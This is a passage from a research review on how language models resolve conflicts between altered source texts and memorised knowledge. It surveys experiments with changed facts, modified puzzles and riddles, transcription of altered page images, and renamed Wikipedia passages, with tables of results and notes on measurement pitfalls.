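The easiest way to score is to search each answer for the changed fact and the original one, but some answers contain both. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a scoring rule that discarded such answers as undetermined, although in some of them the model had pointed out the conflict between the two facts.

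To keep these answers, the researchers counted an answer as flagging the conflict if it contained both versions and objected to the source. Models with fewer than 7 billion weights gave no such answers and a model with 7 billion gave one, but such answers made up a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion. Discarding them therefore hides a growing share of the results as models improve.

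Many researchers score answers with a second language model, which can understand whole sentences. But this judge can also draw on what it learned in training. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The tested model repeated the passage, including its advice, and GPT-4o, the judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

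Kochelka and colleagues measured this problem. They gave nine open models true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects to write up, and scored the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5. False facts lowered the score by 0.05 when Kimi K3 was the judge and by 0.18 when DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same outputs. Kimi K3 agreed better with human readers, but it still scored higher than they did, by 0.35 points on true facts and 0.16 on false ones. The 0.19-point difference between those two gaps is almost four times the 0.05-point drop it was used to measure.

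The models in that study had little knowledge to recite. The best one correctly sorted the facts into true, false and fictional only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The tiny drop is therefore weak evidence about how models handle famous texts.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher changes 200 facts in a classic novel, and a closed-book test shows that the model knows 150 of the originals. When asked about those 150 facts with the altered novel in its input, the model gives 120 text answers, 18 memory answers, 9 flagged conflicts and 3 other answers.

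How often did the model recite? There are three possible rates:

| Calculation | Memory rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 ÷ 200 | 9% | For how many of all the edits did the model recite a known original? |
| 18 ÷ 150 | 12% | When the model knows the original fact, how often does it give that instead of the changed one? |
| 18 ÷ (120 + 18) | 13% | When the model gives only one of the two versions, how often is it the remembered one? |

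The 12% is usually the figure to report, because it covers every case in which the model had something to recite. The 9% is useful for estimating the harm to expect across a document with a similar mix of known and unknown facts. But it depends heavily on that mix, so a researcher could lower it just by adding edits to obscure details. It also assumes that the model gave no memory answers on the other 50 facts, which needs checking because the model may recall facts when given the novel that it failed to recall without it.

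The 13% is the memorization ratio that Longpre and colleagues used, so it allows comparison with older work. But it can mislead because it leaves out flagged conflicts. Suppose a second model gives 60 text answers, 18 memory answers, 69 flagged conflicts and 3 others. It recites 12% of the time, like the first model, but its ratio is 18 ÷ 78, or 23%, which looks much worse only because it flags conflicts more often.

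For a grounded task, another useful measure may be the share of answers that report what the document says, with or without a warning. For the first model, this share is (120 + 9) ÷ 150, or 86%.

With only 150 facts, these rates are only approximate. The 95% confidence interval for the 12% rate runs from about 8% to 18% even if the facts are independent, and facts from one novel often aren't.

### What the task asks for

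Sun and colleagues tested whether the same conflict has different effects in different tasks. They took questions for which published sources support more than one answer and identified the answer each model believed. They then gave the model one of three passages: one that agreed with its belief, one that plausibly contradicted it, or one that an editing model had made implausible. In one implausible passage, the US Navy adopted a torpedo in 1752.

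In one task the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. In another it had to answer from the passage alone, and in a third it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. The results for Qwen2.5-14B show how much the task matters. The copying scores measure overlap with the right sentence, and the other scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
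|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer from memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Conflict between the passage and the model's memory did not harm copying, but it hurt both of the other tasks. Memory interfered with answering from the passage, especially when the passage was implausible, and the passage interfered with answering from memory, especially when the passage was plausible. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and to 71.8% with an implausible one. Its accuracy from the passage was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's memory.

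Two further tasks required the model to report both sides. In the first, it had to combine a contradicting passage with its own knowledge, and in the second, it received two passages that disagreed. Every model did better on the second task when the conflicting passage was implausible, though Qwen2.5-14B gained only about two points.

The team also tried adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised accuracy to 85.5% when the model was supposed to answer from the passage, almost as high as without any conflict. But when it was supposed to answer from memory, accuracy fell to 4.1%. Repeating the passage also made models rely on it more, and it lowered accuracy from memory less than the explanation did.

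It is less clear whether firmer instructions help. The team tested "try to", neutral and "you MUST" versions on two small models and concluded that the pattern across passages stayed the same. But their detailed figures for Mistral-7B show the reverse of their main experiment. Under all three instructions, the model answered more accurately from a passage with a plausible contradiction than from an agreeing one.

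These questions were also multiple choice, except in the copying task, so the remembered answer could appear among the options. This may have led models to answer from memory more often than open questions would. Because the facts were contested, models may also have remembered them less firmly than they remember who narrates *Gatsby*.

### One source, a prior answer, or an instruction

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they had tested three different situations, which he calls regimes. He ran all three on five recent models, using 450 questions from PopQA, a set of simple factual questions such as who directed a film. He sorted the questions into obscure, middling and famous by Wikipedia page views.

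In the first regime, the model sees one false sentence, such as a claim that somebody else directed the film, followed by the question. In the second, the model first answers the question from memory. In the next turn, the user says that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and asks again. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions specify whether to use the document or the model's own knowledge.

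The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer. The first two columns cover only the famous facts, and the last covers a mix.

| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
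| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When given only the sentence, the first four models adopted the false answer in 94% to 100% of cases, whether the fact was famous or obscure. Several features of the set-up made the models more likely to follow the text. The input was a single short sentence that stated the false answer directly and contained nothing to support the original. The model had not already given another answer, and the prompt included no reason to doubt the source. Jeripity Venkata attributes the result mainly to the quality of the evidence: a clean sentence contains no sign that it is false, whereas a passage with one name swapped may still include details that fit the original. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because it used only clean sentences.

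The models also followed the false sentences partly because they often didn't know the right answer. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the 450 questions correctly, and the results include all 450. But this can't be the whole explanation. In another version, the prompt included both GPT-5.5's own earlier answer and the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time when its earlier answer had been right, and 98.3% when it had been wrong.

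Fame clearly mattered when a model had given its own answer in an earlier turn. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for 94.6% of obscure facts but only 71.0% of famous ones. DeepSeek's low figure is harder to interpret because the model gave neither answer in about a quarter of these cases.

Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time, including Llama, which often hadn't done so with the bare sentence. When told to use their own knowledge, three of them almost always ignored the same sentence. So the rate at which a model answers from memory is hard to interpret without knowing its instructions.

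Jeripity Venkata's models followed their instructions every time, but models given similar instructions in *Task Matters* still fell back on memory. The most likely reason is that Jeripity Venkata's models could copy a name from the one sentence they had, while those in *Task Matters* had to work out an answer from a passage, sometimes an absurd one, and choose from a list. Nobody has run both designs on the same models and facts, so this is a guess.

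### Wording, repetition and surrounding text

Fouilhé and colleagues studied smaller details of the input, mostly using false statements about capital cities. Some tests covered all 31 models, and others covered only Pythia, a family of open research models in several sizes.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stated the false fact twice instead of once | Every Pythia model gave the text answer in 85% to 97% of cases |
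| Replaced a plain question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | Memory answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 0% to 95% |
| Put 128 tokens of biology between the statement and the question | Text answers rose from 29% to 93% for one Pythia model and fell by 39 points for a Ministral model |
| Put 512 tokens about other capitals around the statement, instead of after it | Text answers from one Pythia model fell from 29.6% to 7.8% |
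| Compared models before and after the extra training that follows general training | Memory answers fell by 13 points on average for Qwen3 and rose by 21 for the Ministral models trained to follow instructions |

They also tested whether models favour memory more for countries that people write about often. This held for 17 of the 31 models but not for the two largest Qwen3 models. One possible reason is that these two were trained on so much text that they know even the rarely mentioned countries well.

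One test replaced "The capital of Poland is London" with "The capital of Poland is not London". The largest Pythia model's preference for London fell by 42 points, but the smallest model's hardly changed. The smallest model was apparently repeating a city name that appeared nearby in the text, regardless of what the sentence meant. So an answer taken from the text shows that the model used the text, but not necessarily that it understood it.

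All of these models received raw text to continue, without chat formatting, and few users would begin a question with "Of course". The size of the swings may therefore not carry over to chat models, but the swings are still a good reason to ask each question in several wordings before reporting a rate.

### From short passages to whole books

Almost all of these rates come from a sentence or a short passage, and there are reasons to expect different rates from a novel. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, tested the effect of length on two small models, using questions that each model consistently answered the same way from memory. As they hid a contradicting passage in more irrelevant text, the models answered from memory more often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between passages that agreed with its memory and passages that contradicted it widened to as much as 10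 points.

Liu, by contrast, found that adding up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text barely reduced a small Qwen model's performance. The results may be compatible, because the model had no memorized answers to compete with Liu's secret codes. Length might do little harm by itself but make a model less likely to follow the text when it remembers a different answer. The two experiments used different models and tasks, though, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

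The unchanged text in an altered novel should favour memory, because nearly every page matches what the model has memorised, and Cooper and colleagues found that a longer opening helped a model to recall more of a book. But a novel may mention a fact like Carraway's job many times, and repetition strongly favoured the text in the experiments with capitals. A detail that appears once, in the middle of the book, lacks that repetition. The memory rate is therefore likely to vary a good deal within a single novel, and an average from short passages can't predict it.

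The obvious way to find out would be to change the plots of famous full-length novels and count the four outcomes. No published benchmark appears to do this. Those that come closest try to keep memory out of the test instead of measuring it:

- *∞Bench* (2024) gives models whole novels in which the main characters and some other prominent entities have new names, with the plots left alone.
- *XL²Bench* (2024) replaces key information throughout long works of fiction, and in the questions about them, as one of several precautions against memorised text.
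- *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), the paper that introduced NoCha, relies on recently published novels.
- *PRELUDE* (2025) keeps the original books but invents earlier lives for their supporting characters, and asks whether each is consistent with the story.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* changes the plots of stories, but the longest are 4,000 words, and the models had to find contradictions rather than choose between the text and their memory. There is little testing on complete famous novels with a changed fact beyond Anthropic's one-line edit to *Gatsby*, and the staff had told the model to look for a change.

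## Well-known puzzles and passages with one thing changed

A famous riddle avoids most of the problems of altering a novel. It is a few lines long, so a researcher can easily check that no trace of the original fact remains, and the model does not have to keep track of a long input. It also has one well-known answer, and changing a single word or number can make that answer wrong.

For example, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) alters an old riddle in which two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. The original answer is that there are only three people: a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish and still have one each, so there are four people. If a model still brings up the grandfather, it is answering from memory, and wrongly, because three people would have a fish left over.

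But a model can also get an altered puzzle wrong without recalling the old answer. It may have learned that riddles have tricks and make up a new one, or it may use a method that usually works on similar puzzles. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these errors from those caused by recalling the old answer.

### The chameleon puzzle

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 puzzles that are common on the web and changed each one slightly to make the answer obvious, calling the results "unpuzzles". One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

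The chameleons can't all become the same colour. If P is the number of purple chameleons and Y the number of yellow ones, no meeting changes the remainder when P + 2Y is divided by 3. When a purple chameleon meets a yellow one, P and Y both fall by 1, so P + 2Y falls by 3 and the remainder stays the same. The other two kinds of meeting don't change it either. At the start P + 2Y is 43, which leaves a remainder of 1. If all 45 chameleons were the same colour, P + 2Y would be 45, 90 or 0, each of which leaves a remainder of 0.

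The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now the answer is yes, because the 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. The original answer is no, so a model that recited it would be wrong.

OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but it applied the method it remembered from the original puzzle to the new numbers in the text. It calculated the remainder, found that it was now 0, and concluded that all the chameleons could turn maroon. This doesn't follow, because the remainder can only rule an outcome out. The model never mentioned the simple pairing. Anyone who checked only the final answer would have missed the faulty reasoning.

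### How often models repeat the old solution

Four people checked the models' answers to all 97 altered puzzles. They also counted the wrong answers whose solution was almost identical to the original puzzle's. These are some of the results:

| Model | Originals solved | Altered versions solved | Old solution repeated (out of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 31 |
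| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 14 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 20 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | Not counted |

Malek and colleagues made this count for eight models, which gave about 477 wrong answers. In 214 of these, or 45%, the model repeated the old solution almost exactly. Another 178 contained an assumption or step from the original, and the remaining 85 or so showed no sign of the original. The models also borrowed from the original in 54 correct answers, as o1 did with the chameleons. The researchers left out o3 because it often gave only a final answer, though its wrong answers usually matched the original answer.

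These figures don't show whether the models could have solved the easy versions if they hadn't known the originals, so the researchers reworded 64 of the altered puzzles and kept the logic the same. The chameleons became football supporters: 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

All nine models in this test did better on the reworded puzzles. GPT-4o improved the most, from 33% to 52%, and o3 the least, from 75% to 80%, a difference of only about three puzzles. The resemblance to the original was therefore part of the problem, but not all of it, since o1 still solved only 59% of the reworded puzzles. The improvement may understate the effect of memory, because models may have recognised some of the puzzles even after rewording. Three groups that convert each other in pairs are a fairly distinctive set-up,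 whether they are lizards or football fans.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, ran a similar test on eleven models with 25 puzzles and 149 altered versions. The commercial models dated from October 2024 to May 2025. The models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the altered versions o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five open models scored from 22.1% (Mistral 7B) to 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B).

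The researchers use "phantom recall" to mean repeating a memorised solution that no longer fits. However, they sorted errors by type of faulty logic, such as insufficient evidence or an unsupported assumption, so their breakdown doesn't show how many wrong answers the models had recalled. Some of the altered puzzles are also odd. In one, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without wetting its fur, on a hot day in heavy rain. The weather rules out the usual answer, that the river was frozen. In a multiple-choice version, the alternative is that the dog is bald, which a model could miss without having memorised anything.

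The team also told the five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions. The models' scores rose by 5 to 10 points, but four of the five stayed below 40%.

### Conditions that models notice and then dismiss

A model that fails an altered puzzle may have noticed the change and dismissed it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied such failures in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* using PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 questions based on ten puzzle ideas. One is Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which the monthly number of pairs begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never grows. One reasoning model decided that they were only "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Another question included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between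 pegs. A model took this statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

These models had clearly read the condition, since they wrote objections to it. To see how common this was, the researchers had a language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution took the puzzle's conditions into account. Qwen3-32B's solutions did so 96% of the time when it used its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering, but only 37% of its answers were right.

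Thinking made several models worse at these questions:

| Model | Correct with thinking off | Correct with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |

Jang and colleagues also measured how far the reasoning drifted towards the original problem. They compared each paragraph with a worked solution to the original and another to the altered version, then calculated

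contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original's solution ÷ all paragraphs

Accuracy hardly fell until this ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the ratio tended to rise as the solution went on. They seem to have gradually returned to the old way of solving the problem as they worked, rather than giving a stored answer immediately.

The evidence doesn't show that reasoning makes recitation worse in general. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong. Those are different models, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Some PuzzleTrivial questions also had several plausible answers. The researchers added an instruction to find the simplest one, and a model that thinks for longer has more chances to settle on a different one.

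The team tried two remedies on a companion set of altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Without either remedy, Qwen3-32B solved 29.6% of the altered problems. Hints, such as a note that the problem contained no typos, raised its score to between 36% and 43%. Cutting its thinking off after 2,000 tokens raised the score to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the unaltered problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

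### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues tested nine newer models on 30 riddles and 30 matching questions that look like riddles but have plain answers. Each model answered every question ten times, with thinking off. On average, the models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the plain questions. A hundred adults got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the plain questions right.

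When the models got a plain question wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time. This figure counts any clever reinterpretation, whether or not it is the original riddle's answer, so it measures the style of the answers. To test whether the models had memorized the riddles, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

| Model | Real riddles | Plain questions | Riddles continued almost word for word |
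|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |

When a model's recall of a particular riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of correctly answering the matching plain question were 24% lower. The analysis accounted for differences in riddle difficulty and overall model ability. This is decent evidence that stored answers caused some of the errors on the plain questions, although it is a correlation.

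Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a model can know a riddle well and still read the altered version. It continued as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored more than 50 points higher on the plain questions.

The test may exaggerate the problem somewhat. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to work anything out. Phrasing a question like a riddle also suggests that the person asking wants a trick answer. The researchers accept that looking for a trick may be a sensible bet, but argue that the models still failed to check whether the question needed one. The human participants saw the same wording and mostly took the plain questions at face value.

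Two papers from November 2026 add some evidence on whether models recall stored answers or reuse familiar reasoning. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used published logic puzzles with some clues removed, so that each had several valid solutions, including the original. A model reciting from memory should favour the original. Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo and gpt-oss-20b chose it only 0.2 to 1.3 points more often than the researchers had forecast for models with no memory of it, well within the margin of error. However, these models are fairly small, and nobody knows whether they had seen the puzzles in training.

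The other paper, *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), tested whether models apply familiar physics formulas in conditions where they no longer hold. With thinking off, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 lost 12 to 32 points on problems built from the researchers' own templates. On altered versions of existing benchmark problems, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable loss, while DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 13 points. So a habit of reasoning can cause errors even in GPT-5.5, at least with thinking off, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the problems.

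Fascendini and colleagues seem to have tested the newest models with published scores on altered riddles, so it is unclear how often the strongest models of late 2026 recite, particularly with thinking on.

### Copying text from an image

A wrong answer to a riddle may come from poor reasoning or from misunderstanding what the user wants. Copying is simpler, because the right output is whatever is on the page. Sun and colleagues found that models copied a sentence just as well when it contradicted what they had learned, but those models received the sentence as text. A model given an image of a page must first recognize the letters, and it may write likely words instead of the ones on the page.

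Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* on 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They took text from web pages, changed about 5% of the characters, and turned the result into clear images. They scrambled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and replaced letters in others with random or similar-looking ones. They then asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages. Most were vision-language models, which are language models that also take in images, and two were traditional character-recognition programs.

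For the English pages with scrambled words, the researchers reported how often each system got a scrambled word wrong and what share of those errors restored the original word. Multiplying the two gives the share of all scrambled words that the system silently corrected:

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words silently corrected |
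|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46.4% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues describe the third column as a share of all scrambled words, but it can't be, because the error rates are far too low. Silent correction is therefore rarer than their paper suggests. It still matters in legal or medical records, because a corrected word looks right, so a proofreader is unlikely to question it.

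The altered words also led to more errors in transcribing the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.4% of words wrong on clean pages, but on pages with scrambled words it got 2.9% of the untouched words wrong. Telling this model to transcribe everything exactly, without correcting anything, roughly halved the extra errors that scrambling caused.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found more serious changes in real documents. They tested 17 systems on 175 pages, mostly typewritten, from an archive of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. The vision-language models did well by the usual measure, the percentage of characters wrong. On the median page, Qwen 3.6 with thinking on got 1.7% wrong, compared with 5.7% for DocTR, the best traditional system.

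But some of their errors changed what the documents said. The models added names to lists of people and replaced one person or country with another, usually where the image was legible. They also corrected spelling, though not consistently: Qwen 3.6 fixed "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone. The standard prompt had told models to preserve the spelling and invent nothing. The study gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it can't show how common they are. Still, in an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses, one wrong name could matter more than many misread letters.

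Neither study shows that models replace words on a page to match a text they have memorised. The Uruguayan documents are so obscure that models are unlikely to have memorised them. The substitutions more probably reflect general patterns the models have learned about which names and countries appear in such documents.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that models restore altered words from their knowledge of ordinary language rather than memory of the page. They highlighted one altered word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but never for words made of random letters. If it had remembered the page, it could have restored those too from the rest of the sentence, but random letters give no clue to a model that only knows English. Few ordinary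 web pages are famous enough for a model to have memorized, however, so this result is only weak evidence of how a model would read a page of Jane Austen.

A direct test would replace one ordinary word in a famous passage with another. *Pride and Prejudice* opens with the claim that a rich single man must be in want of a wife. If a model were given an image of that sentence with "horse" in place of "wife", the sentence would still be correct English, so a transcription with "wife" would almost certainly come from memory and not from an attempt to fix the language. The same kind of swap in an obscure novel would show how often the model misreads. No published study appears to have done this. The closest example is the anecdote about the tablet to Ea-nasir, in which a model asked to decode one translation returned a more popular one.

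## Replacing every name to make a known text unfamiliar

An altered copy of *The Great Gatsby* in which Nick Carraway sells pianos contradicts what a model has memorised about the novel, but its names, places and sentences can still prompt the model to recall the original. Replacing the names is meant to prevent that recall. Suppose a researcher changes Carraway to Tobin Marsh, Gatsby to Aldo Kerrin and West Egg to Plover Point. A model that has memorised a lot about Nick Carraway has no memorised facts about Tobin Marsh, so it has to find his job in the text.

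Renaming measures how much familiarity with a text helps a model. The researcher asks matching questions about the original and the renamed text and compares the scores. If a model gets 90% right on the original and 80% on the renamed text, familiarity may account for the 10 points. The model may have recited those extra answers, or it may have read the original and followed it more easily because it already knew who everyone was, as people do when they reread a book.

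A renamed text occasionally exposes recitation directly. If an answer about Tobin Marsh mentions Gatsby, the name must have come from memory, as "Voldemort" did in OpenAI's renamed Harry Potter story. But a model can also recognise the novel and answer from memory using the new names, and searching for the old names would not reveal that. Researchers use the same method on identifiers in programs and citations in court rulings.

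### Keeping a renamed text consistent

Careless renaming can make a text contradict itself, and then a lower score says nothing about memory. The team behind *MemoReason*, from the bank BNP Paribas and other institutions in Paris, took passages from Wikipedia and marked every person, place, organisation, date and number in them. They then wrote rules for the replacements:

- **Consistency:** Each person or place keeps the same new name throughout, and related words have to match. An invented country needs its own adjective for its people.
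- **Sums:** If a passage mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up.
- **Order and gaps:** Events stay in the same order. If something happened "a year later", the new dates must be a year apart.
- **Plausible ranges:** New numbers stay fairly close to the old ones, so that nobody lives to 800.
- **Fit:** A left-wing party can't have a name that sounds monarchist.
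- **Non-existence:** The new names must not belong to anyone or anything real, which the team checked on Wikipedia and with a web search. Tobin Marsh would fail, because Marsh is an ordinary surname.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, rules, questions and new names, and a program chose numbers that satisfied the rules. Fifteen people then checked the drafts and corrected almost half of the questions and answers. The work took about 200 hours, or two hours for each passage of roughly 2,300 characters. At that pace, *The Great Gatsby* would take over 200 hours, though a novel has fewer names and numbers per page.

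Some descriptions identify their subject without a name. The team made phrases such as "the greatest sprinter" vaguer, but could not do this everywhere. In one renamed passage, the country of Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and sets up a short-lived commonwealth, which dissolves during a conflict. In 1949 Tarvien Molquesp forms the current semi-presidential system. Anyone who knows some French history will recognise the Fourth Republic, the Algerian War and Charles de Gaulle, and a model might too.

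The questions must also match. On CofCA, a 2024 benchmark, models scored lower with invented passages than with real ones. *MemoReason* criticises the benchmark for using different passages and questions for each. If the questions about the invented passages were harder, that alone could explain the gap. And when a model answered one of those questions wrongly, there was no original answer to compare its answer with. *MemoReason* makes a similar objection to RepLiQA, another 2024 benchmark, which compares results on invented documents with results on a separate set of real ones.

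### What nine models lost

*MemoReason* contains 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. A quarter of the questions ask for something the passage states outright. The rest require arithmetic, working out dates or ages, or some other inference. In each of these four groups, a third of the questions have an answer that changes with the names and numbers, a third have one that stays the same, and a third have none in the passage, so the model should decline to answer. The team made ten renamed versions of every passage and told the models to use only the document.

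| Model | Original passages | Renamed passages | Drop in points | Drop on reasoning questions whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 2.95 | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 2.74 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 6.5 |
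| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 8.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 | 7.8 |

Claude's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, so it made 78% more mistakes. Every model did clearly worse on reasoning questions whose answer changed. The largest drop for any model and question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inference questions that didn't mainly involve numbers or dates. Only three of the nine models showed a reliable drop on reasoning questions whose answer stayed the same.

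All nine models also did worse when they only had to find a changed fact stated in the passage, and for six of them the drop was larger than chance would explain. So renaming affects simple lookup as well as complicated reasoning.

Claude answered some questions correctly only after the names were replaced. These made up 2.1% of its correct answers on the renamed passages. By comparison, 5.5% of its correct answers on the originals became wrong after renaming. Where renaming helped, the real names may have prompted Claude to recall facts that didn't belong in the answer. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), which replaced names with labels such as "location 1", suggests this explanation for one of its eleven benchmarks.

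More reasoning raised GPT-OSS 20B's scores but didn't close the gap between original and renamed passages. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 3.1 points lower on renamed passages. At medium effort, both scores improved but the gap grew to 4.4 points, and it stayed there at high effort. These changes in the gap were small enough to be due to chance.

The team then replaced only some of the names and numbers. Across the seven models they tested this way, accuracy was generally lowest when 50% to 80% were replaced. Claude scored 91.88% with 80% replaced and 92.30% with all replaced. A partly renamed passage may be harder because the remaining real names lead the model to recall facts that the new names contradict. But no model's accuracy rose by as much as one percentage point after its low, and the team did not show that the rise was more than chance.

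### Were the wrong answers memories?

One question asks how many years passed between Velanthor's liberation and the founding of its current system. The correct answer is 11. For France, which was liberated in 1944 and founded its Fifth Republic in 1958, the answer would be 14. OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9, which is wrong for both countries.

*MemoReason* calculated how often a wrong answer to a renamed question matched the original answer. For reasoning questions, the rate was between 1.0% and 3.2%, depending on the model. The paper concluded that the models rarely failed by simply copying a remembered answer.

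These rates probably understate the copying. On questions that only required finding a stated fact, Claude gave 41 wrong answers and its rate was 1.0%, but 1.0% of 41 is less than half an answer. The figure makes sense if the team calculated a rate for each of the 100 questions and averaged them, counting a question with no wrong answers as zero, as they describe doing in a follow-up test. A single question whose wrong answers all matched the original would then produce the 1.0%. Each question was asked about ten renamed versions, so that question could have had one to ten wrong answers, and between 2% and 24% of the 41 may have been copies.

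The same calculation for Claude's 325 wrong answers to reasoning questions gives between about 6 and 60 copies, or 2% to 19% of them. Even 60 copies would be 2% of Claude's 3,000 answers to these questions.

A more basic problem with concluding that models rarely recite is that renaming itself should reduce copying. A question about Velanthor doesn't mention France, so even a model that would recite facts about France is unlikely to answer 14. Low copying here is therefore poor evidence about how models treat a text that stays recognisable, such as a famous statute with one amended deadline.

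The team tested this possibility by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. In this altered text, the names can still prompt a model to recall the original figures. The four models tested still had copying rates of only 1.95% to 3.22% on reasoning questions, though these were averaged in the way that understates them. This is much better evidence that models seldom recite when they are given a short passage and told to use nothing else, and it agrees with Jeripity Venkata's experiment with a similar instruction. However, a passage of a few paragraphs is much shorter than a novel, and neither experiment shows what models do without the instruction.

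If the models weren't copying, why did they do worse? They may have lost the help of familiar facts, but invented names could also be harder to work with in any text, including one that no model has seen. *ALIAS* (2026), a study of formal software specifications, found that renaming lowered a Qwen model's correctness by 4.9 points on tasks absent from its training. Memory could not have caused that drop. A renaming test therefore needs unfamiliar texts as a control:

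effect of memory = drop on known texts − drop on unseen texts

If renaming lowers a model's score by 8 points on a classic novel and by 5 on an unpublished one, for instance, only the 3-point difference is evidence of memory.

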